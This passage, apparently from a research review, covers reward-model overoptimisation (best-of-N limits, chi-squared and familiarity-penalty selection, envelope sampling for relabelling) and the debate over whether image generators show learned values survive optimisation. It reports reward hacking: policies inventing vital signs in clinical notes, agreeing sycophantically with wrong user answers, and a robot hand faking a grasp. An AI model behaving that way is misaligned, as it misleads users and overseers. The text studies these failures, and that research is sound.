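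Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, this means increasing the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. They also prove that a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$ is achievable, which for large $M$ is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The recommendation is only a rough guide, because even this small difference in gain corresponds to a very large difference in the number of candidates. With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to the prompt, $p\sqrt{2M}$ gives hundreds of candidates, while $pM$ gives hundreds of thousands.

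Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from an unchanged policy and found the value of N that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The $\log M$ curve fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better in tests with larger proxies and noise-free labels.

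Either way, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The measured peaks also somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because Aouad and colleagues chose N using the gold score, which a developer would not have.

The new law keeps part of the 2022 formulas and adds a term in $\log M$. The part it keeps is the rising part of the best-of-N curve, since a gain proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ is the same as a gain proportional to $d$. But the law describes the best achievable gain, not how quickly true value falls past the peak, so it doesn't replace the terms in $b$ and $b'$. The theory doesn't explain the fall either, because its proof that the gain is achievable uses a proxy that is better calibrated than real ones. That proxy's score is exactly the expected true value given the comparisons, so raising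 the average score always raises the average true value.

The study also didn't train a policy. It tested best-of-N and exponential tilting, which is the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, but it applied the formula by reweighting the same 8,192 answers. Neither test could include an answer that the unchanged policy had not produced, so both are closer to retrieval than to reinforcement learning.

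### Coverage and when best-of-N is enough

An accurate reward model can still give poor results if optimisation favours answers unlike those on which it is accurate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this using coverage, a measure of how well the starting policy already covers the good answers one would like to produce. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that gives such answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, the coverage coefficient is

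$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A low $C$ means good coverage. If 1% of the starting policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ gives only those, in the same relative proportions, $C$ is 100.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's answers. Developers can keep this small by training the reward model on such answers. The average absolute error on answers from $\pi^*$ is then at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 100$, this bound is 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor, because for any method there is a problem in which its answers are worse than those of $\pi^*$ by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

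For best-of-N, they show that the shortfall compared with $\pi^*$ is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely, which gives rare errors more influence. With a typical error of 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at 100 answers and 1 at 10,000. If values range from 0 to 1, it then guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-N really does get worse at about this rate.

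In best-of-N, N needs to be large enough to find good answers and small enough to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rather than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

Best-of-N is close to optimal when $\pi^*$ doesn't make any single answer much more likely than the starting policy does. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all answers $y$. Then N only needs to be somewhat larger than $C_\infty$, and the shortfall is again proportional to $\varepsilon$. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition if the policy is right reasonably often, because every correct answer can be equally good. In the example with 1% correct answers, $C$ and $C_\infty$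 are both 100.

### A penalty that limits rare answers

To avoid the decline at large N, Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their method samples answers with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ controls caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It first draws N answers to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a set of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary answer. A larger N makes the result closer to the formula but doesn't make the method greedier, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

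This is the optimal policy when the penalty is based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. An answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. In the example with three kinds of picture, setting $\beta = 0.01$ makes almost all the output excellent pictures and about one in two million artefacts. Artefacts would make up more than half of the output only if $\beta$ were over a million times smaller. With a KL penalty, no setting gave a mean value above about 1.21 out of 2. Like best-of-N, the method depends on artefacts being rare in the starting policy's output.

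The measured benefits were much smaller. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH is harder. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 answers per problem.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
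|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The new method clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N was worse than taking a single answer. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but kept N fixed. They suspect that best-of-N did well because the answers were either right or wrong, a case in which it should do well under their theory. The new method may be more useful when quality is a matter of degree, but these experiments didn't test that.

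### Penalising answers that look unfamiliar

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, even when the reward model judges them correctly. They adjust the score of each answer instead. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The predictor tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so its error serves as a penalty:

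$$r'(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,\|P(y)-T(y)\|^2,$$

where $T(y)$ is the reward model's activations, $P(y)$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-N then uses $r'$ instead of $r$.

The predictor was trained on GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with OASST as the reward model. It was also tested on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

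| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large N and also raised the best accuracy. But choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well, and on the other two sets it did better than combining the score with the penalty. The results show that the penalty was useful, but also that OASST was a poor guide to these problems.

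Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format, and typical answers often followed it. In one published example, a long, wrong answer ignored the format. It ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates on the reward model's score, but 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues describe the penalty as favouring answers in the required format. It isn't clear how well the penalty would detect a familiar-looking answer with a subtle error.

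Predictors with the full architecture reproduced the reward model's activations more closely than the lightweight ones, but selecting answers with them gave lower accuracy at large N (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). This is probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers too well. Predicting the activations of a random network also worked less well, with an accuracy of at most 74.9% at N = 512, so the penalty seems to depend on what the reward model has learned.

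All these tests selected answers from an unchanged policy. A policy trained on $r'$ might learn to produce answers that exploit errors in both the reward model and the predictor. Selecting from 512 answers tests the penalty much less severely than such training would.

### Labelling the answers that optimisation will reach

Developers can also correct the reward model before they optimise against it, usually by alternating between training the policy and collecting new comparisons on its latest answers. The 2022 formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is higher by $b'd\log k$. Gao and colleagues note that this can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Each round also needs more labels and another training run.

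*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which answers people should label when there is only one chance to correct the scorer. A random sample from the starting policy will mostly miss rare answers that the scorer overrates, although optimisation may make them common. The method, envelope sampling, considers a range of scorers close to the current one. It samples each answer in proportion to the highest probability that optimising against any of these scorers could give that answer.

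Developers can first optimise a copy of the policy against the uncorrected scorer and sample answers from it. They keep a larger share of the rarer answers so that the sample covers many different errors. Experts label the sample, and the developers use the labels to correct the scorer. They then optimise the original policy against the corrected scorer.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The scorer, a language model that judged whether a note was complete, rewarded notes for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, even invented ones. They labelled eight notes, using either ordinary samples or envelope samples, and had another language model rewrite the scorer's instructions based on the labels. They then trained the policy on the scorer's preferences.

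After 128 updates, 19.8% of the notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes were ordinary samples, compared with 1.0% when they were envelope samples and 1.6% for the original policy. Average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with ordinary samples and rose to 0.658 with envelope samples. Both corrected scorers led to more complete notes, so a developer who checked only completeness would have missed the difference.

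A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The policy could give only the correct answer or the user's, and before optimisation it agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. The scorer rewarded agreement, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on envelope samples it was 2.1%. Ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000 draws to include all 116 possible answers to the 58 questions, compared with about 450 for envelope sampling.

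The trivia experiment is close to an ideal case, because Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimal policy exactly instead of training one, and each label fully corrected the score for one answer. The theory also assumes that the true value is reasonably close to the score, which developers usually can't check. In the clinical experiment, a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated quality instead of physicians. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the scorer's instructions, so the two models may share some errors.

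### What a gold model can establish about human judgement

A synthetic gold model lets researchers measure true value for far more answers than people could rate. The gold labels in the 2022 study were also perfectly consistent, so careless or disagreeing annotators can't have caused the overoptimisation. The proxies failed to match a reward model with the same basic architecture. Matching human judgement would probably be at least as hard, though the curves don't show how much harder.

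A fall in the gold score shows that the proxy has diverged from the gold model that supplied its labels. A rise is weaker evidence that people would like the answers more, because the gold model is also learned and can score unusual answers wrongly. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. This answer had a higher gold score, 0.55, although most people would surely prefer the first.

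Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may be strongly correlated with one another, so a synthetic experiment could differ from a real one. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, part of the overoptimisation will not show up in the gold score. Similarly, in image-generator training, several preference scores rose while overall human ratings did not improve. The KL divergence at which a gold score peaks is therefore not a safe limit for a system trained on human preferences.

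A reward model that agrees perfectly with human labels can still fail if the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. A gold model can't measure this kind of failure, because its own score defines success.

Experiments with checkable answers avoid some of these problems. On GSM8K, both Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that best-of-N gave fewer correct answers when N was large, so the decline is not just a product of synthetic gold models. But mathematical correctness is much narrower than human preference, and these experiments only selected outputs from an unchanged policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

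## The dispute over what image generators show about learned values

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Some researchers have long worried that a small mistake in describing those goals could be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early work on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by a goal that leaves out one important part of it could be almost worthless. For example, a system that maximised enjoyment but ignored variety might have people repeat one pleasant experience forever.

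Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the usual argument for catastrophe into three steps. Superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aimed for would probably be about as bad as an empty universe, and such systems would then probably make the future go badly. She uses image generators to question the second step. A description of a face that leaves out the nose doesn't describe a normal human face, so one could call faces fragile, as human values are said to be. Yet generators trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. StyleGAN, which produced her examples, learned from such photographs without a list of the parts a face needs. If machine learning can learn such a complicated concept from examples, the complexity of human values is not in itself a reason to expect failure.

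Grace had already questioned the fragility argument in an earlier essay, where she doubted that any gap at all between a description and what is truly good would lose everything. One difficulty with this question is that the size of a gap depends on how one measures it. A toy model makes the point. Let $u$ be the value of a state of the world, $x^*$ the best state, and $\delta_j$ the distance from $x^*$ in direction $j$. For small distances,

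$$u(x^*+\delta) \approx u(x^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j h_j\,\delta_j^2,$$

where $h_j$ measures how sharply value falls in direction $j$. An error of 0.1 costs 0.00005 if $h_j$ is 0.01, and 0.5 if $h_j$ is 100. Value can therefore be robust to some errors and fragile to others of the same size. Brightening a dog photograph changes many pixels without affecting what it shows, whereas removing the nose from a portrait changes few pixels and ruins it. The approximation holds only near $x^*$, so it can't tell us what happens when an optimiser moves far away.

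### Sampling a face and searching for the best one

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace's later post that he would be impressed when the image a model considered most face-like looked human. His objection depends on the difference between two ways of getting an image:

$$x = G(z),\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat x = \arg\max_x s(x).$$

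A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a picture, and it works if typical values of $z$ give realistic faces. A search for the image with the highest score works only if the scorer $s$ is right about every image the search might select. A utility function is a scorer that assigns a number to each state of the world, and developers would want one so that a system could choose states or plans with high numbers. Critics of Grace's analogy argue that staying accurate under this kind of optimisation is much harder than modelling typical cases. On this view, StyleGAN's success is evidence that a network can learn what faces are usually like, but not that anyone could safely maximise a learned score for faces.

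One response is that the most face-like image is easy to find. The most probable value of $z$ is a list of zeros, and when StyleGAN gets that input it produces an ordinary face. But the most probable input need not give the most probable image. If $G$ is invertible, the density of an image is

$$p(x) = \frac{p(z)}{|\det J_G(z)|},$$

where the determinant measures how much the generator stretches the space around $z$. A probable input in a heavily stretched region can give an improbable image.

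The most probable output usually isn't the best one either. Under a model of human essays, the most probable text might be one word, or the same word repeated over and over if the comparison corrects for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants neither that text nor a typical essay. Critics therefore think that being able to tell how good an essay is matters more for this purpose than being able to write typical ones.

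### Combining the scorer with a prior

Defenders of the analogy reply that good image systems don't look for the bare maximum, because it gives bad pictures. These systems combine a model of realistic images with a judgement of whether an image fits the request. If $P(x)$ is the prior and $p(c\mid x)$ is a classifier's probability that image $x$ shows a face, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x\mid c) = \frac{P(x)\,p(c\mid x)}{p(c)},$$

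where $p(c)$ is the classifier's average probability over images from the prior. Sampling from this distribution gives images that are both realistic and face-like.

This is the KL-penalised optimum $\pi_b$ with the score set to $\log p(c\mid x)$ and $b=1$. Many systems give the classifier more weight by raising $p(c\mid x)$ to a power $w$, which is the same as setting $b=1/w$. Ordinary sampling and pure maximisation are therefore opposite ends of one scale, and the two sides disagree partly about where on that scale a useful AI system would have to operate.

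At $w=1$ the prior gives strong protection. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no image becomes more than $1/p(c)$ times as likely as it was under the prior. If $p(c)$ is 1%, the limit is 100, the same as for best-of-100. Artefacts that make up a billionth of the prior can then make up at most one in ten million of the outputs, however highly the classifier scores them.

The protection weakens as $w$ rises. Suppose good faces make up 1% of the prior and the classifier gives them a probability of 90%, while it gives the one-in-a-billion artefacts 100% and everything else zero. Artefacts become more common than good faces once $w$ exceeds about 153, or about 23 if the classifier gives good faces only 50%. Moderate guidance can therefore be safe even if the scorer's highest-scoring image is worthless.

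Defenders suggest that AI systems could plan in the same way. A generative model would propose possible futures, and a learned utility function would steer it towards good ones. Defenders acknowledge that when developers give the scorer more weight in such planners, the plans have higher predicted utility but become less realistic. They reply that developers can improve the scorer and the generative model together, and that a better generative model often gives better results even with the same scorer.

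Experiments in training image generators give some support to both parts of this answer. After training against HPS, Hong and colleagues' large generator still beat their small one on consistency and realism, even though the training had lowered both of its ratings. The stronger prior improved the final pictures, but further optimisation against the same scorer still didn't help. *The Image as Its Own Reward* updates the scorer as the generator changes, which is closer to what defenders have in mind.

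### Trading quality for typicality

Critics accept that staying close to the prior keeps images realistic, but object that it does so by giving up quality for typicality. The loss is small for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a common kind of picture. It could be large if the desired outcome is unlike anything in the data, and critics expect that most good futures would look strange to people today.

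Conditioning on c can make an outcome at most $1/p(c)$ times as likely, so the possible increase is larger when c is rarer. If good outcomes make up only a billionth of the prior, conditioning on them can make an outcome up to a billion times as likely. Artefacts that are equally rare, and that the scorer rates equally highly, would then make up half the results. Without conditioning, both the artefacts and the wanted outcomes would be very rare.

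If a planning system can't predict consequences well, a penalty for unusual behaviour may keep it close to familiar plans instead of familiar outcomes. Familiar plans may not be enough to achieve something new, such as curing a disease that nobody has cured.

Defenders reply that a planner can learn from its own attempts, which would make new kinds of plan familiar to it, and that people plan for futures unlike their past. Learning from its own output would help a system get beyond its original data, but it would also weaken the protection that comes from staying close to that data. Even if each round of training can at most double the probability of any outcome, 30 rounds can make an outcome about a billion times as likely. The scorer would need new human judgements along the way, or its errors could build up as they do in reinforcement learning.

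Critics also made a testable prediction about image generators. Suppose developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those with faces, then used a classifier to guide it towards faces. Critics predict that getting good faces would be very fiddly or impossible, and that the results would tend to look weird and nightmarish.

There doesn't seem to be a direct test of this prediction. Fort and Whitaker's experiments are a reason to doubt its strongest version, because they produced recognisable pictures from CLIP without a generator. A generator that has learned about skin, hair, lighting and sculpture might need only a little help from a good scorer to produce a recognisable face, though that is still some way from a good portrait.

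A fair test would train two generators on the same images, except with faces removed from one set, and guide both with the same scorer at many weights. People would then rate the faces each generator produced. The researchers would have to decide whether to remove statues, cartoons and animals too, since these contain much of the same structure. If the generator trained without faces did almost as well as the other, general knowledge of images would be enough to produce at least one new category. If it produced no faces or only distorted ones at every weight, that would be good evidence for the trade-off between quality and typicality.

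### Testing what a system picks

A simpler proposal, from the discussion of Grace's earlier essay, was to find the image that a cat classifier scores highest and see whether it looks like a cat. If it did, then by analogy the world a machine scores highest might be good too. The existence of adversarial examples does not settle the question, because an optimiser might never pick them. Searches over raw pixels have mostly produced noise, while searches with suitable constraints have often produced recognisable pictures, so the answer depends on the search as well as the classifier.

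In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) proposes a benchmark that measures this kind of failure more directly. He thinks adversarial examples are a poor test of it, because any classifier that makes mistakes is vulnerable to someone looking for them. For example, if a 99% accurate classifier and a 99.9% accurate one have uncorrelated errors, the first is wrong in about 10 out of 11 of their disagreements. Anyone with access to both can therefore easily find inputs that fool the first.

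In the benchmark, a program receives examples of inputs and their values under a hidden function $f$. It then names the input $\hat x$ that it expects to have the highest value. Its penalty is the regret,

$$\max_x f(x) - f(\hat x).$$

Most inputs have negative values, just as most random actions by a powerful AI system would be bad. The program can also abstain and receive a value of 0, which is better than choosing an input it is too unsure about. For example, if an input is worth 1 when the program is right about it and −4 when it is wrong, choosing that input is better than abstaining only if the program is more than 80% likely to be right.

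The organisers can make the task harder by adding errors to the examples or by restricting the program to a region with few or no examples. Without this restriction, the program could pick the best input it had already seen, which a real system often can't do because the right action depends on its circumstances. An adversarial example is a special case in which the region contains only two inputs, chosen to fool the program. John_Maxwell considers this test artificial because the world rarely limits a system to two options, one of them a trap.

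For images, people would rate the program's choices. In one test, a system that has seen only tawny cats would have to produce a good black one. In another, the organisers would fix the strangest pixels of an unusual cat picture and have the system fill in the rest. Both are milder versions of the test without faces, since the system has seen cats but not quite the kind it has to make.

John_Maxwell wants to know whether the rate of negative choices can fall well below 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was even below 0.1%, a program would have to solve about 3,000 independent problems without a negative choice. He suggests generating problems in bulk by using many different regions for each function, though problems that share a function would not be fully independent. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that training a system to do well at the game would take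 a lot of computation, because each training example requires training another model. John_Maxwell replied that researchers could also use the game to compare existing methods, such as quantilization and its competitors, without training on it.

### Whether alignment needs a robust scorer

Alignment may not require a scorer that stays accurate under unlimited optimisation, even if no such scorer can exist. Some defenders of Grace's point about faces think that critics misread it. In their view, Grace was responding to the idea that a learned model would leave out something essential, and image generators are good evidence against that idea whether or not their discriminators can withstand attack.

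A related argument is that an agent doesn't have to seek whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. A person who values friendship thinks of some things to do, and their idea of friendship influences which one they choose. They don't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of having met a friend. The image that most strongly activated a person's face-recognition circuitry would probably look bizarre too, but people don't try to find it.

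In her discussion of goal-directedness, Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards particular goals without being utility maximisers, which always choose whatever is best by one consistent measure. No physical system can maximise utility exactly, because that would take too much computation.

How much reassurance this offers depends on how hard the system searches. A system that considers a billion plans, or changes them step by step to raise the score, is much more likely to find a plan its scorer overrates than one that picks the best of ten sensible plans. This is true even if the system has no desire to maximise anything. The faces from StyleGAN don't show which kind of search a future AI system would use. Critics also expect competition to favour systems that pursue goals more effectively, which may mean searching harder.

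People can tell almost immediately whether a portrait shows a convincing face, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a plan would have good consequences, or whether a situation that looks good really is good. Critics argue that replacing the learned scorer with perfectly careful human labellers would not solve this, because optimising for their approval could produce outcomes that look good to the people checking them but aren't. Face generation has no real equivalent of this problem, because a picture that looks exactly like a face to everyone has achieved its purpose.

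The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a generator produces one deformed face in a million, nobody is harmed and the developers can correct it. A system with the same failure rate that made a million independent, irreversible decisions would have about a 63% chance of making at least one serious mistake, and good average performance wouldn't limit how bad that mistake could be.

In an earlier essay, Grace argues that if AI systems gradually become part of the world while people can still modify or replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Critics and defenders are closer on this point than their argument about faces suggests. At least some defenders agree that freezing a system's learned values and then greatly increasing its abilities could go badly, but they expect the values to keep improving as the system learns.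 Critics worry that this improvement would stop when the human feedback did, and that the system could then exploit any remaining errors.

Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. One side wants to predict what will probably happen, and treats the steady progress of image models as evidence. The other wants a way to check that a particular system is safe before anyone relies on it. An engineer designing the world's longest bridge would want at least a detailed simulation, even if most earlier bridges had stayed up. Both sides could agree on the probability that a learned concept matches the human one and still disagree about whether it is enough to justify relying on the system.

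### Learning values and acting on them

Another objection to Grace's analogy is that the difficulty was always getting an AI system to act on human values. A sufficiently capable system would understand them, just as it would understand chemistry or engineering, but might not be motivated to act on them. Likewise, a network's knowledge of what faces look like doesn't determine what another system will do with that knowledge.

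Defenders answer that timing matters, because developers who want to build human values into a system's goal need a good model of those values before the system becomes too powerful to correct. Before deep learning, it was less obvious that such a model would be available in time. Evidence that networks learn complicated concepts early therefore makes one part of the problem look easier, though developers still have to connect the system's behaviour to the right concept.

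In an old thought experiment, a developer trains a system to produce happiness using pictures of smiling people, and it eventually fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. On one reading, the system never learned what happiness was. On another, it did learn, but it came to pursue "smiling shapes" instead of "happy people" because the training examples fitted both. Better learning would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

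Face generators mostly avoid this ambiguity because their training data are examples of what developers want. No comparable collection of good futures exists, so developers have to rely on human choices, ratings and descriptions, which are indirect evidence of what people value.

Generated images are strong evidence against the claim that machine learning will leave obvious parts out of a complicated concept. Experiments that maximise scores are equally strong evidence that good typical samples don't show a scorer is safe to optimise. Further image experiments could measure how much a prior helps when the target is rare or missing from the data. But they can't show what an agent will be motivated to do, how hard it will search for plans, or whether people will notice and correct its mistakes in time. Those questions require experiments on agents that choose and carry out plans.
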